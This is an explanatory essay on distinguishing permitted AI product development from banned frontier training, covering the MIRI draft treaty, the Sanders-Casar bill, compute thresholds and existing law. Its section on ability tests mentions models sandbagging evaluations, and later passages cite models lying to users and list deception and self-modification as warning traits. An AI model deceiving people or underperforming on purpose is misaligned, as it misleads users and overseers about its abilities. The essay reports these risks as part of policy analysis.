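# Separating permitted AI product development from prohibited frontier training under a treaty

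## What a ban on frontier training would stop and what it would allow

A ban on frontier training would stop companies and governments from training general AI systems that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. A general system, such as ChatGPT, is useful for many kinds of work, unlike software built for a single job such as reading X-rays. People who propose such a ban usually want companies to keep selling products that use AI. They often base their proposals on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which restricts weapons while affirming the peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

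No treaty of this kind exists for AI, but there are drafts. The fullest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (the "MIRI draft"), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

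### How companies make and sell a model

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers automatically. In the first training run, called pre-training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data, has it predict the next piece, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the model can produce fluent text on almost any subject, though it mostly just continues whatever it receives. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform.

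In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model further on narrower material, such as example answers written by people. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the training reinforces whatever scored well. Lighter versions of this work are usually called fine-tuning. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and can also make it much more capable. Because the parameters change throughout, the MIRI draft counts all of it as training. The draft also extends the term "post-training" to cover any further training, once the agreement is in force, of a model that already existed, however large the run.

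When training ends, the parameters stay fixed and customers can use the model. Running the model to get outputs is called inference. Companies sell inference through an app or through an API, a connection that lets another company's software send requests to the model for a usage-based fee. Scaffolding is ordinary software around the model that supplies instructions, fetches documents, keeps notes between sessions and lets the model operate tools such as a web browser. A contract-review product for law firms may be just scaffolding around another company's model. Neither inference nor scaffolding changes any parameters, so neither is a training run under the MIRI draft.

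A typical AI startup rents a frontier model over an API, writes scaffolding for a particular trade, and sells the result. Some startups also fine-tune an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. A few train small specialised models from scratch, for speech or medical images. The initial training of a general model at the frontier takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few laboratories do it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those laboratories also do large-scale post-training, sell inference and build their own scaffolding.

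A ban would change little in the daily work of a startup that only rents models. But much of the improvement in such a startup's product comes from switching to the supplier's newest model, and under a ban the supplier would have no newer model to offer.

### Why some proposals restrict research as well

Models improve through more computing power, better algorithms and better data. More computing power means more chips running for longer. Better algorithms, which include network designs and training procedures, produce the same ability with fewer operations. Computing power is the easiest of the three to count under a treaty, because the chips are expensive physical objects made by a handful of manufacturers.

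A limit on computing power alone would slow AI progress but not stop it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) argues that even a cap below the amounts developers commonly use today would not pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving. Scher and colleagues, using estimates that Anson Ho and others published in 2024, report that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability have historically fallen to about a third each year. A single invention can bring faster progress. Ho's group credits the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving, equal to around two years of average progress.

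A fixed cap would become less effective as training becomes more efficient. In the MIRI draft, the smallest prohibited run is a hundred times the size of the largest run that needs no supervision. If the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, it will fall a hundredfold in a little over four years. A model that would need a prohibited run when the treaty is signed could then be trained in a run that nobody checks. The threefold rate is a historical average and might slow, particularly if a treaty stopped the large experiments that contribute to it, but a drafter can hardly count on that.

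There are two ways to respond to better training algorithms. One is to keep lowering the cap, which requires monitoring ever smaller computers. Scher and colleagues expect this to extend eventually to ordinary consumer machines, which they doubt anyone could monitor and think nobody should. The other, which they propose, is to slow algorithmic progress by restricting the research behind it, though they grant that such restrictions are "controversial and normally a bad idea". Research into better training methods would then be regulated even at a company whose training runs stay far below the cap.

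### From a compute cap to a full draft

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a short treaty that would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24. Separately from these limits, it would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence. Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, called the limits imperfect proxies and provided for a review at least once a year, expecting algorithmic progress to require lower limits.

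The 2023 text bans the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the cap. A company that had built its product on such a system would have had to stop using it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, takes the opposite approach and includes no mechanisms for implementing a ban. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. The statement's page now shows 71,390 signatures. According to the institute, early signatories included eight Nobel laureates, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. It is easier to get such a range of people to support an aim than a numerical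 limit. The preamble is positive about "innovative AI tools", but the statement offers no test for distinguishing a tool from a step towards superintelligence.

MIRI's team published its draft the following month, and it supplies much of what the statement lacks. New training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that predate the agreement would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. An international technical body could make exceptions, including above the 10^24 limit, for work such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Research into better general training methods or more efficient AI chips would be prohibited or monitored, while research for a specific application, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted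 as long as it did not advance general abilities. Any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors. Existing models could keep running, and companies could keep selling access to them. The United States and China would lead the arrangement, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues describe their figures as guesses that need more study.

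The draft treaty permits existing models partly because it is too late to prevent them. By the MIRI team's count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's main ceiling by mid-2025. Many of these models have published weights, and no government can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. At first, the best legal foundation for a product would be an old model, better than anything a company could lawfully train from scratch. The date of signature also matters a great deal, because whatever developers have finished by then stays in use. Scher and colleagues accept that controls on training are no longer enough if somebody has already trained a model that could do catastrophic harm merely by running.

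A full treaty would probably come in stages. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft outlines a path that begins with domestic chip tracking and a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for acts such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Advance notice of large training runs would come later, followed by binding limits.

### The case for a ban and the case against

Supporters want a ban mainly because they fear that developers will build a system they cannot control. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so supporters would rather stop early than try to find the point at which models become dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. They add that a halt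 would also give more time to deal with mass unemployment and misuse, and so might appeal to people who do not share the fear of losing control. They think the ban has to be international because an American pause alone might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

Opponents' first objection is that broad restrictions forgo the benefits of better AI, as Finke notes, and those could be large in medicine and science. The MIRI team concedes many of the other objections to its own plan: costs to industry and financial markets, the loss of the American lead, the risk that inspections leak secrets, and new powers over chips and researchers that an authoritarian government could abuse. Some people who worry about AI safety also doubt that a treaty is the way to achieve it. In the newspaper column *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that appeals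 to each country's self-interest may achieve more than any top-down accord, and points to Chinese companies that have begun to publish safety tests.

Much of this disagreement is about how likely the catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten will accept heavy restrictions that seem to have no benefit to someone who thinks the risk fanciful. But even supporters of a ban need to know whether inspectors could enforce it without closing down the ordinary AI business, and that question can be at least partly answered without settling the odds of extinction.

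### Where politics stands in December 2026

Governments are a long way from adopting any of these drafts. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in September 2026, which would also make it American policy to seek international agreements on the subject. It has not passed, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Some pressure is coming from inside the industry, where more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

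CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a line of communication on AI safety. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If that usage sticks, it will complicate the drafting of a treaty, because drafters need separate terms for the superintelligence they want to ban and the artificial intelligence they want to allow.

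The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, but neither side has announced anything from the meeting that would limit training. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology. Trump then told reporters that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China's official account gave the AI safety talks one line, Thorbecke observes. The most specific claim came from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who said on 20 November that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A rule to that effect would cover how armies use finished models.

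### One set of people, chips and methods

Suppose the politics changed and governments wanted to sign. They would still have to separate two activities that share almost everything.

A startup that sells a coding assistant might fine-tune an open-weight model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Its engineers would use the same kind of chip as a frontier laboratory, much of the same published training code, and methods familiar to the laboratory's staff. Some of them may have worked there. If they found a way to get the same improvement from half the computation, they would cut the cost of their product. They may also have found a way to train general models with less computation, which is the kind of research the MIRI draft is meant to restrict.

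The draft's exemption for specific applications does not clearly cover models built for programming. It covers research that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities", but a model that improves at writing software may also improve at planning and reasoning, and it could help AI researchers write their own software. A hospital's image classifier fits the exemption much more clearly.

It is also hard to tell permitted from prohibited work by looking at the chips, because a data centre that answers customers' questions during the day could train a new model at night on much of the same hardware. Job titles don't help much either. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they would restrict, which makes it feasible to interview them, but these are also the people product companies most want to hire. Even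 an honest account of a company's purpose is of limited use, because a training run that begins as product work produces a model and a method that can both be used for other purposes.

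## Choosing what triggers the ban

Every ban needs a trigger, which is the fact that an inspector or a court must establish to show that an activity is illegal. The five candidates for frontier AI are the disaster people fear, the system's abilities, the developer's purpose, the method or type of system, and the computing power used to train it.

Two example products help to compare the possible triggers. The first is a general coding assistant that a startup makes by fine-tuning an open-weight model with reinforcement learning. The second is a medical imaging model that a hospital supplier trains from scratch on labelled scans. It can only mark possible tumours.

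| Trigger | What an inspector could check before any harm | Coding assistant | Medical imaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feared outcome | Nothing | Legal until the disaster | Legal |
| Measured abilities | Test results, once the model exists | Probably banned if it is among the best | Legal |
| Developer's purpose | Plans, emails, interviews with staff | Legal if the company only wants to sell it | Legal |
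| Method or type of system | Training code and data | Banned, or legal only with a permit | Legal |
| Computing power | Chips, running time, electricity | Depends on the size of the training run | Legal unless the run is very large |

The imaging model is legal almost everywhere in the table. Nearly all the difficulty is with products like the coding assistant, which are useful because they are general.

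### Waiting for the disaster

Some campaigners want to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. Hernandez (2025), a corporate lawyer who has worked at multinational technology companies, argues in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* that such a ban fails as law. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that performs at about human level across all kinds of mental work.) The main objection is that a rule that depends on an outcome can't be enforced until the outcome happens, and after an extinction nobody is left to enforce it.

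The word "could" lets the rule apply earlier, but a court would then have to decide whether a particular model could end humanity, with no agreed way to measure that. The coding startup could not find out beforehand whether its product was lawful.

Hernandez would instead ban precursors, the features that make the disaster possible, and attach strict liability to them. A regulator would then not need to prove that anyone was careless or meant to break the rule. Hernandez points to existing laws that work this way. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even if nobody intended a breach. European manufacturers are liable for a defective product however careful they were. American export controls penalise supplying restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended.

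Hernandez argues that an AI ban needs a precise definition, even though courts apply vague ones every day, because society can absorb an error in an ordinary case, such as a killing wrongly classed as manslaughter, but could not absorb one here. Vague rules also encourage companies to do as much as they can without clearly breaking them. Multinationals do this with tax, and Hernandez guesses that they get away with perhaps 80% of what the law was supposed to stop. Fines do little to discourage them, because a rich company can treat a fine as a business cost. Hernandez fears that an AI ban would copy the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits selling and using certain systems, such as those for social scoring, but leaves companies free to build them internally.

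Hernandez recommends nuclear arms control as the model, with its limits of 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kg over 300 km. The comparison is a little loose, because nuclear inspectors use the plutonium and uranium figures as accounting quantities and the missile figures come from a voluntary export-control arrangement. A bigger difficulty is that these are all physical quantities, whereas Hernandez's example AI precursors are abilities, such as self-copying without help, acquiring resources at scale, and systematically deceiving people, which can't be measured in kilograms or kilometers. Hernandez regards compute caps as the blunt proxy that policymakers will turn to if lawyers stay out of the discussion, but a compute cap is the closest AI equivalent to a limit on plutonium.

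One commenter replied that most proposed bans already rely on computing power or chip counts. Hernandez agreed that the original claim had been too broad, and said that a hard limit on chips, though imperfect and possible to bypass, was at least "tractable". Another commenter wanted to start with a deliberately overbroad definition and narrow it as knowledge improves, because the industry might grow too powerful to regulate while everyone waited for a better one. Under that approach, the coding startup would be banned at first and might be exempted later.

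### Testing what a system can do

A limit on abilities comes closest to what people worry about. Inspectors would give the finished model a set of tasks, such as breaking into a computer network or improving another model's training code, and ban it if it scored above a set level. The imaging model could not attempt the tasks. A leading coding assistant might do well at both, since the skills that let it repair software also let it find security flaws and write AI research code. The ban would then cover the startup even if all its customers used the product to maintain payroll systems.

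Timing is also a problem, because inspectors can't score a model until it exists, and by then the developer holds a file that somebody could steal or publish. Forecasting the score would solve this, but nobody can yet do it reliably. Scher and colleagues warn that controlling the use of a dangerous model would take more invasive measures than preventing its training.

A low score is also weak evidence of safety. A model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or the developer might train it to do so. Even an accurate score applies only to the model as tested, and better scaffolding or a little more training can raise it.

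### Asking what the developer intends

To judge a developer's purpose, inspectors would read business plans and investor presentations and interview engineers. Both example companies would pass, since they want to sell a coding tool and a cancer detector. The most obvious violators would be the leading laboratories, many of which openly aim to build AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks, as Scher and colleagues note. But a laboratory can quickly rewrite its mission statement, and a small company that is only fine-tuning a chatbot could look like a violator if it boasts to investors about superintelligence.

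The international protocol on blinding laser weapons is a precedent for a ban based on intended purpose. It covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. A laser's design gives some evidence of its purpose, but a general model's parameters give much less, because the same model can write both accounting software and AI training code. A startup that sincerely intends only to build products can also advance AI technology unintentionally.

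A commenter on Hernandez's post suggested basing the ban on incentives instead of intentions, by making it illegal to run a company that has an incentive to increase general AI capabilities. The commenter argued that companies often officially forbid something while rewarding employees for doing it, but admitted not knowing how such a law would work. Read literally, the law would apply to the coding startup, whose customers will pay more for a model that reasons better, and to most other companies that sell general models.

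### Sorting systems by how developers build them

Another commenter on the same post would treat every system as AGI unless it belongs to a "verifiably incapable" class. A system could qualify if its developer trained it only on narrow data, such as protein structures, or if it works like today's reasoning models and had only limited reinforcement learning. A governing body could also explicitly approve a system. Under this rule, the imaging supplier could show inspectors its scans and start work. The coding startup would need to stay under the reinforcement-learning limit or get approval.

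This rule has an advantage over testing abilities because inspectors can read the code and sample the data before a run begins. A critic in the thread objected that it forbids too much, comparing it to defining a nuclear weapon as anything not provably free of nuclear material, which would cover a glass of tap water. The commenter who had proposed the rule answered that physicists can calculate the critical mass for a bomb, but nobody knows the equivalent for AGI. That is a fair defence of caution, but the rule will forbid many harmless systems until that threshold is known.

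Drafters could instead list forbidden methods and leave everything else legal. Startups would find this much easier to comply with, but the list would not cover methods invented later. Scher and colleagues warn that approaches other than today's deep learning might need far less computing power, and a list of known methods would miss those too.

### Counting computation

Computing power is the only one of the five triggers that inspectors can measure during a training run. They need to know how many chips a developer is using, how fast the chips work and how long they run.

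A compute trigger depends only on the amount of computation used in training, so it treats a medical imaging model the same as a general model trained with equal compute. A very large imaging project would therefore need an exemption. The trigger would also miss a coding startup that uses a clever technique to get a big improvement from a small amount of additional training.

### How the Sanders and Casar bill combines triggers

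Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines several of these triggers. It would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause work on the most advanced AI, and ban systems with certain warning traits.

When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they published a summary that defined superintelligence in two ways. One definition covered systems whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The other covered systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

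Most researchers use "AGI" to mean a system that merely matches people, and the industry may already have produced one. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that on the day of the announcement OpenAI released Astra, a model that OpenAI president Greg Brockman said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, the summary's wording would have banned Astra.

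The bill that the two lawmakers introduced three weeks later appears to set a higher threshold. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes its first definition as a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, and Cappelletti also reports a test of exceeding human ability. That leaves open whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, and how many domains make up "most", both of which a company would need to know to stay legal.

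The summary also included any system that "can easily be modified" to reach human level. This closes a loophole, since a developer could otherwise stop just short of human level and let customers finish the work. But it also makes a model's legality depend on what other people could do to it. One commenter on Hernandez's post recalled that about four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, university researchers could add similar reasoning to an existing model for under $5,000. If a $5,000 modification counts as easy, a company that publishes a model's weights would have to anticipate every cheap technique invented later. The coding startup would have the same worry about the model it downloaded.

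### The bill's list of warning traits

Hernandez had asked for a ban on precursors, and the bill contains one. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, according to a critical article by Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and the ban would also cover a company's internal use.

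The first trait on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and a system's ability to modify its own functions.

Schlangen's main criticism is that AI already in use has these traits. As evidence, Schlangen cites the sponsors' own press release, in which they warned that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that, by that description, the bill would outlaw the AI that leading laboratories are developing now. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving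 on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company uses AI in its own research. Schlangen writes that people could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but that "automate" has no such qualifier.

The criticism looks mostly right, although a press release does not settle what a statute means, and a court might read "automate" as doing all AI research without people, which would spare many products for now. The wording sets no minimum level of skill, and almost any good coding assistant speeds up AI research to some extent. The deception criterion is even easier to meet, since Scher and colleagues cite several studies in which current models lied to their users. The imaging model has none of the five traits the two articles name. The startup's coding assistant could plausibly have three, and because the ban covers possession,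 the startup's customers might be breaking the law too.

The sponsors describe the bill more narrowly. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs, Roll Call reports. That is true of the pause, which depends on a system's size, but the ban on traits applies at any size. The sponsors may not mind if the ban reaches the leading laboratories' current models. Sanders argued that if company leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar rejected voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk, saying that no other industry works that way. Those are reasons to stop the laboratories from going further, but not to forbid people to possess models that are already in wide use.

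In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and thought it might attract Republican support. That could remove most of the listed traits from the debate, but it would keep the one that best fits coding assistants. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar referred back to the September bill, which, Schlangen notes, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

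### The pause and the penalties

The pause is simpler because its trigger is computing power. It would start at once and apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, ten times the MIRI draft's limit for new models. According to Stan, it would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The pause has no fixed end date, so Congress could prolong it indefinitely by declining to fund the department. After the pause, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, the company would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

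The imaging supplier would probably never come near the figure. The coding startup's own training would also fall far below it, but the training of the open-weight model the startup builds on might not. If the law counts the operations used to train the original model, a week of fine-tuning on a few rented chips could count as advanced AI development.

People who violate the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term that Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. A company could not treat dissolution as a business expense, so this penalty answers Hernandez's complaint about fines.

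The bill doesn't impose strict liability. Its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, Reason reports, and recklessness in American criminal law generally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. An engineer who had no reason to suspect that a model could deceive people would have a defence, but one who had read the sponsors' press release might not. Severe penalties tied to vague traits are bad for a small company, which can't afford lawyers to tell it where the line probably is.

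Other critics object to the ban itself more than to its wording. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called the ban "a profound mistake" in a statement (ITIF, 2026). He argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Allowing companies to build imaging models does not fully answer his objection, because some of those benefits may come from general systems. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI has called for an enforceable agreement between the United States and China. He praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

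### MIRI's presumption about large training runs

The MIRI draft begins by defining superintelligence as AI so far above human ability that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. This definition is much like the bill's clause on disempowering humanity, and it is useless as a test for inspectors for the reasons Hernandez gives. Nobody can run the test, and a developer could always insist that a model falls short of the definition.

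The draft deals with this through a legal presumption that any developer exceeding its limits without authorisation from the international technical body is trying to create superintelligence. Inspectors would measure the training run, compare it with the limit and ask to see the authorisation. They would not have to prove what the model can do or what anyone intended. The developer could dispute the measurement or produce the authorisation, but evidence of harmless intentions would not help.

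In practice this is close to the strict liability that Hernandez wants, with computing power as the precursor. The coding startup has a clear answer as long as its training stays under the limits. An imaging company with an unusually large run would also fall under the presumption and need permission first, even if it were only building a tumour detector. The draft relies on the technical body to grant such permissions sensibly. If the body is slow or too cautious, harmless projects will be delayed or abandoned.

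Scher and colleagues want to prevent dangerous AI abilities, so a dependable test of ability would suit their purpose better than a limit on computing power, if such a test existed. They limit the computing power used in training because governments can verify it and because the limit applies before a dangerous model exists. They acknowledge that nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce such a model. Since they think a limit that is too high could be catastrophic, they set theirs low and accept that it will stop many harmless runs.

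As a fallback for the uncertainty, the draft's first article also commits governments not to allow activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, as the rest of the agreement describes them. The closing qualification matters to companies because, without it, any improvement in a commercial model might count as an advance, and they would lose the clarity that the presumption gives them.

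### When a legal proxy drifts from its purpose

A compute limit is a legal proxy, which means that lawmakers regulate something measurable because it usually goes with the thing they care about, which is too hard to measure. A measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it, which economists call Goodhart's law. A company facing a compute cap will look for ways to get a better model from the same computation, and its lawyers will look for ways to make one large run count as several small ones. The proxy can also weaken without any evasion, because training methods improve.

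Some proxies fit a law's purpose badly from the start. A commenter on Hernandez's post cited the US ban on "assault weapons". The ban was meant to reduce gun deaths, but legislators also wanted to let people keep hunting rifles, some of which are semi-automatic and more powerful than the military-style weapons the law targeted. The limit on magazine size made sense because bystanders may have a chance to intervene when an attacker has to reload. Much of the rest, in the commenter's view, concerned how a gun looked. The example shows how an exemption for a popular product can leave a law regulating appearances, although the comment gives no figures on deaths and so does not establish that the ban failed to save lives. An exemption for "application-specific" AI could have the same result if companies learned to describe general models as legal or medical software.

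The same commenter proposed that the American and Chinese governments publish a long list of forbidden activities, also forbid any other route to superintelligence that someone might discover, and enforce the ban with military force. Hernandez thought this approach would cause a ban to fail. People who had worked on the EU's voluntary code of practice for general AI models had told Hernandez that successive versions grew weaker after comments from the large laboratories. Hernandez expected companies to fight harder over a binding code and to exploit any vague wording left in it.

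A commenter who works in Tokyo offered Japan's National Tax Agency as a counterexample. The agency keeps its boundaries somewhat vague and decides for itself when a scheme that follows the text of the law violates its spirit. It also publishes answers to questions from company lawyers. Everyone takes these answers seriously, but they do not protect anyone who exploits a gap in bad faith. The commenter thought an AI authority could work the same way, and credited the agency's professionalism with preventing corruption. Hernandez doubted that the method would work on companies that can move their riskiest work to another country.

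This kind of discretion would help with drift, because officials could respond to a new training method the week it appears. But it would be harder to use in a treaty than in Japan. A tax agency answers to one government, while the MIRI draft gives the United States and China a veto each. Neither country is likely to let the other's officials decide that one of its own companies has broken the spirit of the rules. Because the two distrust each other, they have good reason to prefer fixed numbers. The MIRI draft therefore sets numerical limits but lets the parties change them after the agreement takes effect, so keeping up with new training methods depends heavily on how quickly the parties can agree.

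## Setting compute limits and counting training against them

The MIRI draft has three limits on the size of a training run and one on the size of an unmonitored computer. Scher and colleagues chose the figures in 2025, with that year's training methods in mind.

The Strict Threshold limits training compute for new models to 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues don't expect a model trained under this limit with the algorithms of that time to be dangerous, and they wanted to leave some room for the algorithms to improve.

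The Strict Post-training Threshold of 10^23 FLOP is meant to stop companies from heavily modifying models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues explain the limit only in terms of these older models, but it would also cover the later stages of building a new model under the draft's definition of post-training.

A developer needs approval for any training run above the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP. A hobbyist would not reach that figure by accident, and models of that size have so far appeared harmless. By monitoring runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the technical body would also learn how much ability developers were getting from a given amount of computation.

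The draft sets the limit on computers at 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or 1,280 GB of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s, and calls anything larger a covered chip cluster. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. A much lower limit would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think governments could find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The memory limit makes it harder to split a large training run among several small sites, because each site can hold only a model of limited size.

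### Estimating the size of a run

For most language models, one multiplication gives a good estimate:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To predict one, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so engineers count only that fraction.

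Suppose the coding startup fine-tunes a dense open-weight model with 30 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of example code. The run takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^8, or 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, which is less than 0.2% of the Monitored Threshold. The startup could train on about 56 billion tokens before it needed approval, and about 560 billion before it exceeded the post-training limit.

The Commission calculates the compute used to train eight small general models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. The smallest run took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens, and the largest took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve all eight runs, even though the models are small enough to run on many laptops.

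Larger models exceed the ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, DeepSeek-R1 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B 5 × 10^24. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further to reason. The difference between their estimates suggests that this extra training used several times the draft's post-training limit, but this is only a rough guess because the figures are rounded.

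The largest laboratories rarely publish compute figures, so few are available for the leading models of 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth has continued, the draft's ceiling is further below the frontier now than when Scher and colleagues chose it.

Inspectors who can't see a model's parameters or data can estimate a training run's compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the running time in seconds, each chip's top speed, and the share of that speed the run achieves. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but often good enough for training. Scher and colleagues assume that a run uses 8-bit numbers and achieves half the top speed, or about 989 trillion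 operations a second per chip. Sixteen chips then perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second, or 1.37 × 10^21 a day. They reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years.

One of the main reasons for setting the cluster limit at 16 is that an unmonitored cluster of that size would take two years to reach the prohibited level, and few developers would wait that long. Such a cluster could still easily pass the Monitored Threshold. The limit is also less effective at preventing further training of old models, because the same cluster would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 in 73 days, which is practical for a company.

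### Thresholds already in law

Several existing laws use computing power to decide which developers have extra duties, but none bans a training run for being too large. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission may lift the classification if the provider shows that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

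A lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, helps to identify general-purpose models. It applies only to models that generate language, or that generate images or video from text, and the Commission makes exceptions for narrow ones. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose. The MIRI draft has no such automatic exception, so the developer of that model would need inspectors' approval, and training with any more compute would require a special exemption from the technical body.

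The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but it now has the means to act on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The compute threshold may change, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of it among the Commission's priorities for the year.

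California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations. Developers it covers must publish safety information and report serious incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

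The MIRI draft would ban new models at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU requires a risk assessment, and a hundredth of that at which California requires a safety plan. The draft's limits aren't necessarily too low, since lawmakers chose the higher figures to decide who must file reports. But counting mistakes would matter far more under the treaty, where a company that overestimates its training compute might cancel a legal product. Under the EU rules, the same company would only do some unnecessary paperwork.

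### What goes into the total

The formula gives the size of a run, but a treaty also has to define where a run begins and ends. The EU guidelines cover this in much more detail than the MIRI draft does.

| Computation | MIRI draft | EU guidelines, for the 10^25 test |
|---|---|---|
| Several runs on one model | Each run has its own limit | All runs by the same provider count together |
| Text a model generates for its own training | Unclear | Counts, including discarded text, unless the data is public |
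| Training the teacher model in distillation | Counts only as the teacher's own run | Does not count |
| Averaging the parameters of several models | No rule | Training of all the models counts |
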